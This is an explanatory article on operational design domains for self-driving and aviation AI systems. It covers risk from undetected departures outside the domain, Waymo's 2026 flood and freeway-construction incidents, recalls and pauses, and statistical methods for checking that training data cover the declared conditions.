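The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. An ODD is the set of operating conditions that a driving system's makers designed it for. It can limit the place, weather and time of day, and require certain kinds of traffic or road features to be present or absent. A Level 4 system, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving inside its ODD and doesn't need a person ready to take over. A Level 5 system would have to handle any road and conditions that a human driver could manage.

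The maker chooses the ODD, and J3016 sets no minimum size, so a shuttle that runs only on one private road in daylight can qualify as Level 4. Declaring an ODD doesn't show that the system works within it, so the maker still needs evidence that it does.

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a common set of categories for writing an ODD down. The delivery robot's might look like this:

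| Category | What it covers | The robot's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Places, surfaces, junctions, fixed and temporary structures | Mapped pavements of slabs, asphalt or brick, with no roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light, dust and smoke, radio and satellite connections | Daylight, dry weather or light rain, a working phone signal |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic and the vehicle's own movement | Up to moderately busy pavements, at no more than 6 km/h |

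No such list covers every condition, so the company must also decide whether the robot may operate in conditions the list omits. The robot's ODD doesn't mention hail, for example. The robot may go out in hail if the company allows everything it hasn't excluded, but must stay in if the company allows only what it has listed. The stricter rule resembles Reiter's closed-world assumption, but it forbids operating in unlisted conditions instead of assuming that they don't occur. The company can enforce this rule even in a town where it hails, as long as something detects the hail.

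### Why a smaller domain needs less data

Suppose the company distinguishes four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, six surfaces and five levels of crowding. That makes 600 combinations, which would need 600,000 images at 1,000 each. The ODD in the table allows one kind of light, two kinds of weather, three surfaces and three levels of crowding. That makes 18 combinations, which would need 18,000 images.

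The restriction also avoids the two problems that reweighting could not solve. The warehouse images still contain no kerbs, but that doesn't matter if the company keeps the robot away from kerbs. Concept shift is also easier to handle, because the company can exclude streets with white stripes until it has labelled some images from them.

The full argument has four steps. The company declares a domain, collects data that cover it, shows by testing that the risk inside it is low, and keeps the robot inside it. If all four succeed, the risk in use is the low risk measured in testing. How to check that data cover a declared domain is a separate subject, but even with perfect coverage, the company still has to keep the robot inside the domain.

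### The cost of an unnoticed hour outside

Let $t_{\text{in}}$ be the share of operating hours that a system spends inside its domain, and $t_{\text{out}}$ the share it spends outside without anyone noticing. Let $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ be the chances of a serious accident per hour in each case. The total risk per hour is

$$R = t_{\text{in}}\,r_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,r_{\text{out}}$$

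Suppose the risk is 1 in a million per hour inside and 1 in 100 outside, and that one hour in 10,000 is an undetected hour outside. Then

$$R = 0.9999\times10^{-6} + 0.0001\times10^{-2} \approx 2\times10^{-6}$$

That single hour in 10,000 outside the domain doubles the total. As a system gets safer inside its domain, its overall safety depends more on staying there. If the engineers make this system ten times safer there, the total falls only from 2 to 1.1 per million hours, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from outside.

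One hour in 10,000 is a demanding target. If conditions would take the robot outside its domain in 1% of hours, the boundary check has to catch 99% of those hours to meet the target. A check that caught 95% would miss five hours in 10,000, and the total risk would be six times the risk inside the domain.

It is also hard to measure $t_{\text{out}}$, which by definition covers only the hours outside the domain that nobody noticed. The company would have to check its logs against an independent record, such as readings from a weather station. By the rule of three, it would need 30,000 checked hours without a single missed departure to be 95% confident that the share is below 1 in 10,000. Those hours would have to be independent, and they rarely are. One rainstorm takes every robot in town outside its domain at once, so 30,000 robot-hours from a dry month would be very weak evidence.

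The value of $r_{\text{out}}$ is usually a guess, because companies mostly test their systems where they intend to use them. They can still lower it by setting the ODD's limits well inside the range of conditions the training data cover. If the robot's training images include moderate rain but its ODD stops at light rain, a robot caught in a slightly heavier shower is still in conditions it was trained on.

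### Errors at the boundary and surprises inside it

The National Academies identify two weaknesses in this approach. One is that checking whether a system is within its permitted conditions often depends on the same error-prone sensing as the task itself. They give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. Satellite positioning can establish which road the car is on, but the car may need computer vision to judge the light and look for fog. If that vision component makes mistakes, the car will sometimes drive in fog that it has classified as clear weather. When the driving model and the weather check share a camera and were trained on similar images, both are likely to do badly in the same unfamiliar conditions, so the check may fail when it is most needed.

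Some limits avoid this problem because the robot can check them without a learned model. It can check the hour against a clock and its position against a map. But to obey a limit such as "no roadworks", it has to recognise roadworks, unless the town publishes a complete and current list of them. A company that wants dependable limits therefore has a reason to define them by time and place, even when the real danger is something else.

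A learned boundary check needs its own training data. According to the National Academies, engineers should try to "surround" the domain with examples of every way the system could leave it. Engineers then face the difficulty of listing everything in advance again, this time for conditions outside the domain. The National Academies add that nobody can verify before deployment that the examples cover all the ways that matter.

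The other weakness is that new things also appear inside the boundary. An ODD can only exclude conditions that someone has thought to name. Any ordinary city's ODD includes the construction worker in yellow who is missing from the training data, and a type of scooter that went on sale last week. Neither triggers a boundary alarm, but they raise $r_{\text{in}}$ in the sum above the value the engineers measured. The National Academies conclude that systems in open worlds need a continuing process that detects new things, collects data on them and retrains the system. They think an industrial robot or a warehouse vehicle can have a reasonably predictable environment, but that a self-driving car's environment is much less predictable.

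### A car that detected a flood and drove on

Waymo repeatedly changed the limits on its robotaxis in 2026, and the results show how well such restrictions work on real roads. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the car detected flood water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). So the fault lay in how the car responded, and unfamiliar input alone can't explain it. More pictures of flooded roads might have helped the car judge the depth, but it already had enough information to justify stopping.

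Slowing down is often a sensible response to uncertainty. The National Academies recommend it for a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, since its cameras may get a better view as it moves closer. But moving closer to flood water is dangerous. A general rule of slowing down can therefore protect against many unlisted hazards and still fail on one that requires a different response.

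Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the domain. It used weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places where faster roads have a raised risk of flooding. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. None needed a garage visit, because Waymo owns them all and had applied the new limits to every one on 20 April. The regulator, NHTSA, regards these limits as an interim remedy and, when it acknowledged the recall, told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent one (NHTSA, 2026).

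Narrowing the domain required no new training data or model, so Waymo could protect a whole fleet within hours of a single failure. But the quality of the weather information limited that protection.

On 20 May, a month after the San Antonio flood, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. TTNews reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash floods, and that Waymo relies on those alerts to plan its service. Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that at least one other Waymo car had trouble in the same storm. Using official alerts meant that Waymo did not have to depend on each car to assess the weather, but an alert can come too late to keep a car off a flooded road.

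Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April. In Texas the company acted on a forecast, before any new incident. Forecasts give more warning than alerts, but they lead to more pauses on days when no road floods. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was right in the short term. He added that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather, because everything else does.

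Smith also thought Waymo needed data on such situations, probably from a lot of driving with people in control. Restricting the domain makes this data harder to get, because cars that don't operate in storms collect no storm data during ordinary service. The company then has to collect it deliberately or keep the restriction.

### Construction zones on freeways

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events in the spring in which Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered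 lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It could have excluded only construction zones, but a car can obey that limit only if it recognises a construction zone, which some of these cars had apparently failed to do. The broader limit ruled out a lot of safe driving, but the cars could reliably check it because a map shows which roads are freeways.

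A permanent fix took longer. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began updating their software on the 16th. The update was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones more weight against other hazards, and slow down whenever they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

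The scenery category in ISO 34503 can include both roadworks and flooded surfaces, so a careful author of an ODD would have considered these hazards. But listing a condition did not ensure that the cars would detect it or respond to it properly.

The widened domain lasted a little over four months, until the two incidents that led to California's freeway ban. On 5 November, three cars entered the construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the encounter with the police cars followed on Interstate 280 the next day (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban from 11 November. Its spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted that the latest ones had followed earlier restrictions and corrective action (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

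The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had stopped freeway service outside California too, and so in all five areas where it had offered it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The cars could still use surface streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

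That condition rightly requires more evidence for widening a domain than for narrowing it. Narrowing takes little evidence because the system only stops operating in some situations. Widening the domain again adds hours of operation in which the risk depends on a repair, and the repair in June had evidently not been enough. Waymo can still collect the evidence it needs because it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

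### When a whole fleet reaches the boundary together

The day after the freeway pause became public, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, in places three feet deep. This time the Waymo cars in news reports stopped at the water. One stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to go through deeper water to pass it. A passenger on Fell Street waited half an hour while three remote specialists tried to move the car into another lane. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes these accounts from local newspapers and blogs.

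The April recall concerned faster roads and these were city streets, so this doesn't prove that Waymo had fixed the San Antonio fault. Still, stopping was a much better mistake to make. It also shows that the two-term sum is incomplete, because whatever a car does after it detects that it has left its domain carries a risk too. The full sum needs a third term for the hours the car then spends stopping, waiting or getting help.

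That third term can grow suddenly because neighbouring cars reach the boundary together. If 1,000 cars each needed help 1% of the time, independently of one another, remote staff would have about ten cars to help at any moment. If a storm stopped half the cars at once, they would have 500. During a power cut in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo's cars needed a person to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights had failed. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and 1,600 cars stalled.

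Waymo paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. on the day of the storm. It said it had followed the forecast and already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). When forecasters predicted another storm together with the year's highest tides, the company stopped the whole Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the bad weather arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Because Waymo scheduled this pause from the forecast, it didn't depend on any car recognising a flood.

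### A limit that Waymo declined

Waymo has not accepted every proposal to narrow its domain. In autumn 2025 the Austin school district listed 19 times the company's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving when children are usually picked up and dropped off. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the regulator asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025).

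Waymo updated its software instead and filed a recall that December. The fault was again in how the cars responded. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said every affected car had received the update. Waymo has still declined to limit its service near schools and says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

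The limit the school district wanted would have been unusually easy to enforce, because school hours and locations are known in advance. It would have kept the cars away from many school buses while Waymo found out whether its software repair worked. Riders would have lost service at busy times of day, and safety might have suffered if those riders had gone by human-driven car instead.

### How the incidents compare with the crash record

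Whether that drawback is real depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. The best current figures, which come from Waymo, strongly favour its cars. On surface streets, its cars have had about three serious crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers over the same distance, which is the 95% reduction the company often cites. Potter adds that Waymo claims 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) quotes a statement from Waymo's safety chief that human drivers have crashes that injure pedestrians at 12 times the company's rate.

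These numbers are good evidence for restricting a domain because they measure the whole sum. Waymo counted crashes in actual service, including any that happened while a car was outside its domain without detecting it. The total was about 0.011 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Any boundary errors the cars made on surface streets were not frequent or harmful enough to cancel that advantage.

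Few, if any, of the 2026 incidents appear in the crash record, however. The cars caught in the spring floods in San Antonio and Atlanta were empty. Waymo says the freeway incidents in November caused no injuries or collisions, and its comparison leaves out freeways anyway. A car that drives at speed through a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to a crash count, although it may have come close to killing a road worker. The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people, because human drivers enter floods and work zones too. A fair comparison would require the per-mile rate for each.

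The restricted domain could also bias the comparison. If Waymo keeps its cars off the road in the worst storms while the human figures include people who drove through them, the cars have had easier conditions. The effect is probably small. If storms accounted for 2% of human miles and tripled the crash rate, they would raise the human average by only 4%, far too little to explain a 95% difference.

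Pausing service also affects safety when passengers switch to human drivers. Suppose heavy rain made Waymo's cars ten times as likely to have a serious crash but didn't affect human drivers. The robotaxis would have about 0.11 serious crashes per million miles, half the human rate, so pausing would cause more serious crashes than it prevented. If the rain made the cars 100 times as likely to crash, pausing would clearly be right. Waymo can't tell from its ordinary service record which estimate is closer for conditions in which its cars don't run, so it has to find out through supervised driving and simulation.

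## How can one check that a data set covers the declared operating conditions?

An ODD protects a system only if the engineers have data from all of it. They compare the data with the declared conditions to check that the data are representative and complete. Aviation engineers have worked out this comparison in unusual detail because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects evidence of both properties from companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft.

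Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center set out a procedure in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). They tried it on two experimental systems that help a pilot avoid another aircraft, one by giving vertical advice, such as to climb or descend, and the other by giving horizontal advice. The engineers choose a target distribution for each parameter in the ODD, compare the data with it, and then check which combinations of parameter values are present. If either check fails, they add data and start again. They check the distributions first because adding data to correct them would also change which combinations are present.

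### Comparing frequencies one parameter at a time

The best source for a target distribution is recordings from real operation. If there are none, engineers can use reference simulations, then a physical or statistical assumption, then expert knowledge or an industry standard. They write down the reason for each choice. For example, the target distribution for the time until two aircraft are closest is uniform, because this time counts down steadily to zero and a recording made at a fixed rate contains each second equally often.

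The engineers then divide the parameter's range into bins. If $p_i$ is the target share of bin $i$ and $q_i$ is its share of the data, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares match exactly. Suppose the delivery robot will spend 25% of its time in each of four districts, and 26%, 24%, 25% and 25% of the company's images come from those districts, respectively. The divergence is then $0.25\ln(0.25/0.26)+0.25\ln(0.25/0.24)$, or about 0.0004, so the fit is excellent.

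A more traditional tool is the chi-squared test, which EASA names in its guidance as one possible method. It compares the number of samples $O_i$ in each bin with the number expected from $n$ samples:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-np_i)^2}{np_i}$$

With 1,000 images, the districts have 260, 240, 250 and 250, so $\chi^2=100/250+100/250=0.8$. With four bins, the test rejects the match at the usual 5% level if the statistic exceeds 7.8, so the company passes. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the statistic is 80 and the company fails. It would start to fail at about 9,800 images, only because it had collected more data. The test measures whether chance could explain the difference, and in 100,000 independent images a gap of one percentage point is almost certainly not chance. The test does not measure whether the gap is big enough to matter.

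Stefani and colleagues ran into this problem with 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each system. The time to closest approach fitted its target almost perfectly, but the test rejected it however many bins they used. (The test also assumes independent samples, and a simulated encounter produces many similar rows.) They switched to Cramér's $V$, which removes the effect of sample size:

$$V=\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$$

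In the robot example, $V$ is about 0.028 with either number of images.

### What the collision-avoidance data showed

EASA's guidance sets no limits for these measures, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own, adapted from common statistical conventions. They describe these limits as engineering guidance.

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
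| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one sample and both measures meet the tolerance set for that parameter's importance to safety, for instance "good" or better. The published results follow.

| System and parameter | Target | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's $V$ |
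|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Vertical: own climb or descent rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.56 |
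| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Four of the eight parameters pass on these figures, but filling the bins isn't enough. The relative altitude data spanned 93% of the declared range, yet in most rows the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other vertically, while the target distribution spread them across 2,800 feet in either direction.

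That failure may be partly due to the target. Stefani and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method, so they based their targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude. When data diverge from an assumed target, one can't tell from the divergence whether the data or the assumption is wrong.

The KL divergence also depends on the probability engineers assign to empty bins, since a probability of zero would make it infinite. Stefani and colleagues use one in a million. Suppose a uniform target has 100 bins, seven of them are empty, and the data are spread evenly over the other 93. The divergence is then 0.58, which counts as a failure. With one in 10,000, it would be 0.26, which counts as "moderate".

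The published values of $V$ seem too small. With 1.97 million rows, a $V$ of 0.0013 for the vertical system's time to closest approach implies a chi-squared statistic of about 3. A test with 100 bins rejects only above about 123, yet Stefani and colleagues report that the test rejected this parameter. In their discussion, they describe also dividing by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), which would explain the discrepancy. If they did, the values for parameters with 100 bins are about ten times too small for the thresholds in the table. Relative altitude would then have a $V$ of about 1.7, a clear failure instead of a good fit, and distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate".

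### Why single parameters are not enough

Suppose the robot company wants to extend its ODD to include night. It expects half of the robot's work to be at night and half to be in rain. Its new data match both figures exactly, so both divergences are zero. But all the rain images were taken during the day, so the company has no images of rainy nights.

In general, if night makes up a share $a$ of the data and rain a share $b$, the share of rainy nights can be anything from $\max(0,a+b-1)$ to $\min(a,b)$. Here, the range is from zero to half of the data.

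In its guidance, EASA therefore expects developers to evaluate a model on all pairs of ODD parameters. This would catch the missing rainy nights but could still miss combinations of three conditions. Suppose the company collects four kinds of scene: quiet dry days, crowded rainy days, crowded dry nights and quiet rainy nights. These scenes cover every pair of conditions but include no crowded rainy nights.

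Checking every combination of all the inputs quickly becomes a huge task, even for the vertical system, which has only five. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides relative altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. The previous piece of advice has nine possible values, so there are $100\times32\times32\times60\times9$, or about 55 million, combinations.

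They treated the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as fixed, which left 192,000. Next they removed combinations that physics rules out as dangerous. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute, and a near collision means coming within 100 feet vertically. If the other aircraft flies level, a near collision in $\tau$ seconds is possible only from a relative altitude of at most

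$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\;100+\frac{3200}{60}\tau\right)\text{ feet}$$

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. They also removed cases in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. The low figure isn't surprising, because the simulations had not been designed for coverage. The list of the other 74,415 combinations is useful because engineers can turn them into new simulations.

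Stefani and colleagues state that these reductions discard no safety-relevant combination. That claim is reasonable for the altitude limit if the other aircraft flies level, but excluding aircraft that are moving apart is harder to justify. If the pilot is 300 feet below the other aircraft and descending, with 20 seconds left, wrong advice to climb could bring the two together, and a test should look for that mistake. Fixing the previous advice could hide similar mistakes, because the network uses that advice as an input.

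A combination counts as covered if at least one row falls within it. Stefani and colleagues state that this shows only that someone tested the combination, and that the model may still behave badly there. If the model fails in 10% of the cases within a combination, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

### Matching frequencies or collecting dangerous cases

Adding one row for each missing combination would enlarge the 1.97 million rows by less than 4% and hardly change the frequencies. Estimating error rates reliably takes far more data. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate in one combination is below 1% takes 300 tests without a failure, or about 23 million tests for all 76,416 combinations. Rare encounters would then appear in the data as often as ordinary ones. Such data would be good for finding weaknesses, but a simple average over them would be a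 poor estimate of the failure rate in actual flight.

The conflict between representativeness and diversity is familiar in certification research. EASA-hosted slides from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning for aviation, call balancing the two "a delicate task".

In testing, much of the conflict can be resolved by weighting the results, as in the survey of quiet and busy streets. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has roughly four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Given enough examples of each animal, either tester could get that figure by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

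A model trained on equal numbers of common and rare cases tends to expect the rare ones too often, which can make its probabilities wrong in use. The National Academies recommend correcting these probabilities after training with data that match deployment as closely as possible, and note that this takes comparatively little data. The company can therefore train on a collection that overrepresents rare cases and keep a smaller set, with cases as frequent as they are in use, for the correction.

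### An accuracy target for every scenario

The National Academies describe scenario-driven development, in which engineers start with a catalogue of scenarios rather than overall frequencies. The catalogue divides the operating domain into situations such as "turning right across a pedestrian crossing", with details like weather and parked vehicles. For each scenario and each learned component, engineers specify how much training data they need and how it should vary. Targets should be stricter for harmful mistakes, and the training method can give those mistakes more weight.

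An average can hide a failure in one group. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a hypothetical railway system that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and two in 100 million dark-skinned people. If the groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets its target even though it is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person as a light-skinned one. Setting a separate target for each group would reveal this, but confirming a rate of one in 100 million by testing would take 300 million cases per group without a miss.

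To estimate how much data they need, engineers train the model on small samples of increasing size and plot its error rate. Suppose the robot gets 8% of scenes with a child near the kerb wrong after 1,000 training images and 4% wrong after 4,000. If the error keeps halving with every fourfold increase, reaching 1% will take 64,000 images. The curve may flatten earlier, because some errors come from blurred images, wrong labels or objects hidden from the camera. If a parked van hides the child in 2% of the scenes, more images of the same kind won't bring the error down to 1%, and the company will need to fit a better sensor or make the robot drive more slowly.

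The National Academies also want a separate team to do the testing, using data it collects to its own requirements. Otherwise the same oversight could affect both the training set and the test that should expose it. The Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are sound.

The overlap between the teams' lists can provide a rough estimate of how many scenarios both teams missed. If one team lists 80 scenarios, another lists 75 and 60 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $80\times75/60=100$. The teams have found 95 between them, so about five are missing. But this calculation assumes that a team is equally likely to find a scenario whether or not the other team found it. Engineers who have read the same standards probably overlook the same scenarios, in which case more than five are missing.

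With scenario targets, the company can set a strict target for children near the kerb without knowing in advance how often they appear there. It still needs to know how often each scenario occurs to calculate the total risk, and it still needs a catalogue that includes the dangerous scenarios. The National Academies call for the catalogue to be exhaustive, which is hard to achieve for a pavement, where the Academies would expect new things to keep appearing.

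### Modelling the frequencies of a whole domain

It is impractical to list the probability of every combination of conditions directly for anything as complicated as a railway or a street. The method in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* starts with a structured description of the objects and conditions in the domain. Engineers then state how common each value is on its own and how the values depend on each other, for instance that warm weather is more likely in summer. An algorithm uses these statements to calculate a probability for every combination. For the robot, engineers would state how rain and darkness are related, because the separate shares of rain and night don't determine how often the two occur together.

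The company can draw test cases from such a model, compare its training data with it, or use it to reweight the results of old tests. According to the paper, the model should divide the domain into classes so fine that the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, so in practice they make the model as detailed as they can.

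The model also allows the company to decide in advance when to stop testing. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is $p_0$ and the company expects the true rate $p$ to be half that. The required number of randomly drawn test cases is

$$n\ge\left(\frac{a\,s(p)+b\,s(p_0)}{p_0-p}\right)^2,\qquad s(r)=\sqrt{r(1-r)}$$

Here $s(r)$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail test with failure rate $r$. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution, where $a$ depends on $\alpha$, the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and $b$ depends on $\beta$, the risk of accepting one that fails at the rate $p_0$. For $p_0=1\%$, $\alpha=20\%$ and $\beta=5\%$, the company needs about 2,000 cases. For small failure rates and the same two risks, the number is roughly $20/p_0$. A limit of one in a million would therefore take 20 million cases, so the paper recommends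 combining the method with simulation.

It also argues against choosing tests purely to cover combinations, because the results then do not reflect how often each combination occurs. It reports experiments in which even rough probability models did considerably better. This is a good objection to quoting the average result of such combination tests as the system's accuracy, but a weaker one to using them to look for faults, because even a rare combination can cause a death.

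All the calculated figures depend on the model being right. If the engineers assume that rain and darkness are unrelated, and the robot's busiest winter evenings turn out to be wet, 20 million simulated cases will give a very precise estimate of how often the robot works in the rain after dark, but the estimate will be too low.

### Inferring the domain from recordings

Sometimes engineers have plenty of recordings but no good description of the conditions, for example with an older system. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the ODD from the recordings. Each recorded state $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$ that equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into one score:

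$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two recorded states contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at some point, the score there is $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. A point belongs to the inferred ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar future states.

They tested the method on the two collision-avoidance systems, whose true ODDs they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Over 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. But when they allowed the method to exclude 10% of states like the recorded ones, it identified only 59% of the test points inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. The recordings contained no states from large parts of either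 domain.

The method works well when the data has gaps in the middle. In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data. The smallest convex boundary around the remaining points wrongly included 54.7% of test points from the missing region, while their method included 4.2%. After they marked the region's recorded states as outside the ODD, the method's error rate fell to 0.55%.

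An ODD inferred this way can't show that the same recordings are complete, because the method draws the boundary around whatever the recordings contain. The inferred ODD is more useful when compared with one that experts wrote independently. Where the experts' ODD is larger, the company needs more data or a narrower ODD. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the method finds where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. If the robot's logs contain many hours of driving too fast past a school, the inferred ODD will include that driving.

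All of these checks are easier for collision avoidance, because a few numbers describe each situation. A camera image has far too many features to sort into bins. EASA points out that nobody can codify every possible background and that checking only simple features such as brightness may be too shallow. It suggests reducing images to fewer dimensions, or using a separate detector that gives a high probability to data from the domain and a low one to data from outside it. Developers then also need evidence that the detector works.

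### What regulators ask for

EASA's most detailed guidance is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Under this guidance, developers should define the parameters of the ODD, set requirements for the completeness and representativeness of their data, and keep separate data sets for training, validation and testing. The test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

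The guidance does not specify that level. It suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each, but it gives no minimum count and lets the box size depend on the precision each parameter needs. It also suggests statistical tests for representativeness, without setting a pass threshold. It says that completeness must be assessed case by case, using several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* accordingly offers a grid for selecting methods.

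For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to be allocated independently, which it explains as sharing no data points with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this definition is too weak, because a company could still put neighbouring frames of the same film in different sets.

The rules are still developing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation that may run without a person present. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. An EASA (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference still presented both documents as proposals.

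The specifications are a response to the EU's AI Act, particularly Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 10 on data. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. One clause, which EASA quotes in slides about its proposal, calls for examining data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety or lead to illegal discrimination. Neither "likely to affect" nor "representative" has a numerical threshold.

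A single divergence threshold for every system would be hard to justify, because the same data can have a different divergence after engineers change the bins or the treatment of empty ones, and a system that advises pilots needs stronger evidence than one that sorts maintenance reports. But a developer who is allowed to choose the target, the bins and the threshold after seeing the data can make almost any data set look representative. EASA recognises this risk and advises developers to decide what the checking method must achieve before they choose the method. A regulator could go further and ask for the target distributions, bins and thresholds in writing before the developer collects the test data.

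## When can the environment be kept stable instead?

When a data set lacks some combination of conditions, the robot company can collect more images or change the streets so that the combination no longer occurs. If it has no images of dark pavements, it could keep the robot in after sunset, which narrows the domain, or put lamps along the route, so that night looks more like day and the robot can work the same hours. Factories have long relied on changing the environment, because engineers there can decide almost everything a machine will encounter.

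### Enveloping and the stable-world principle

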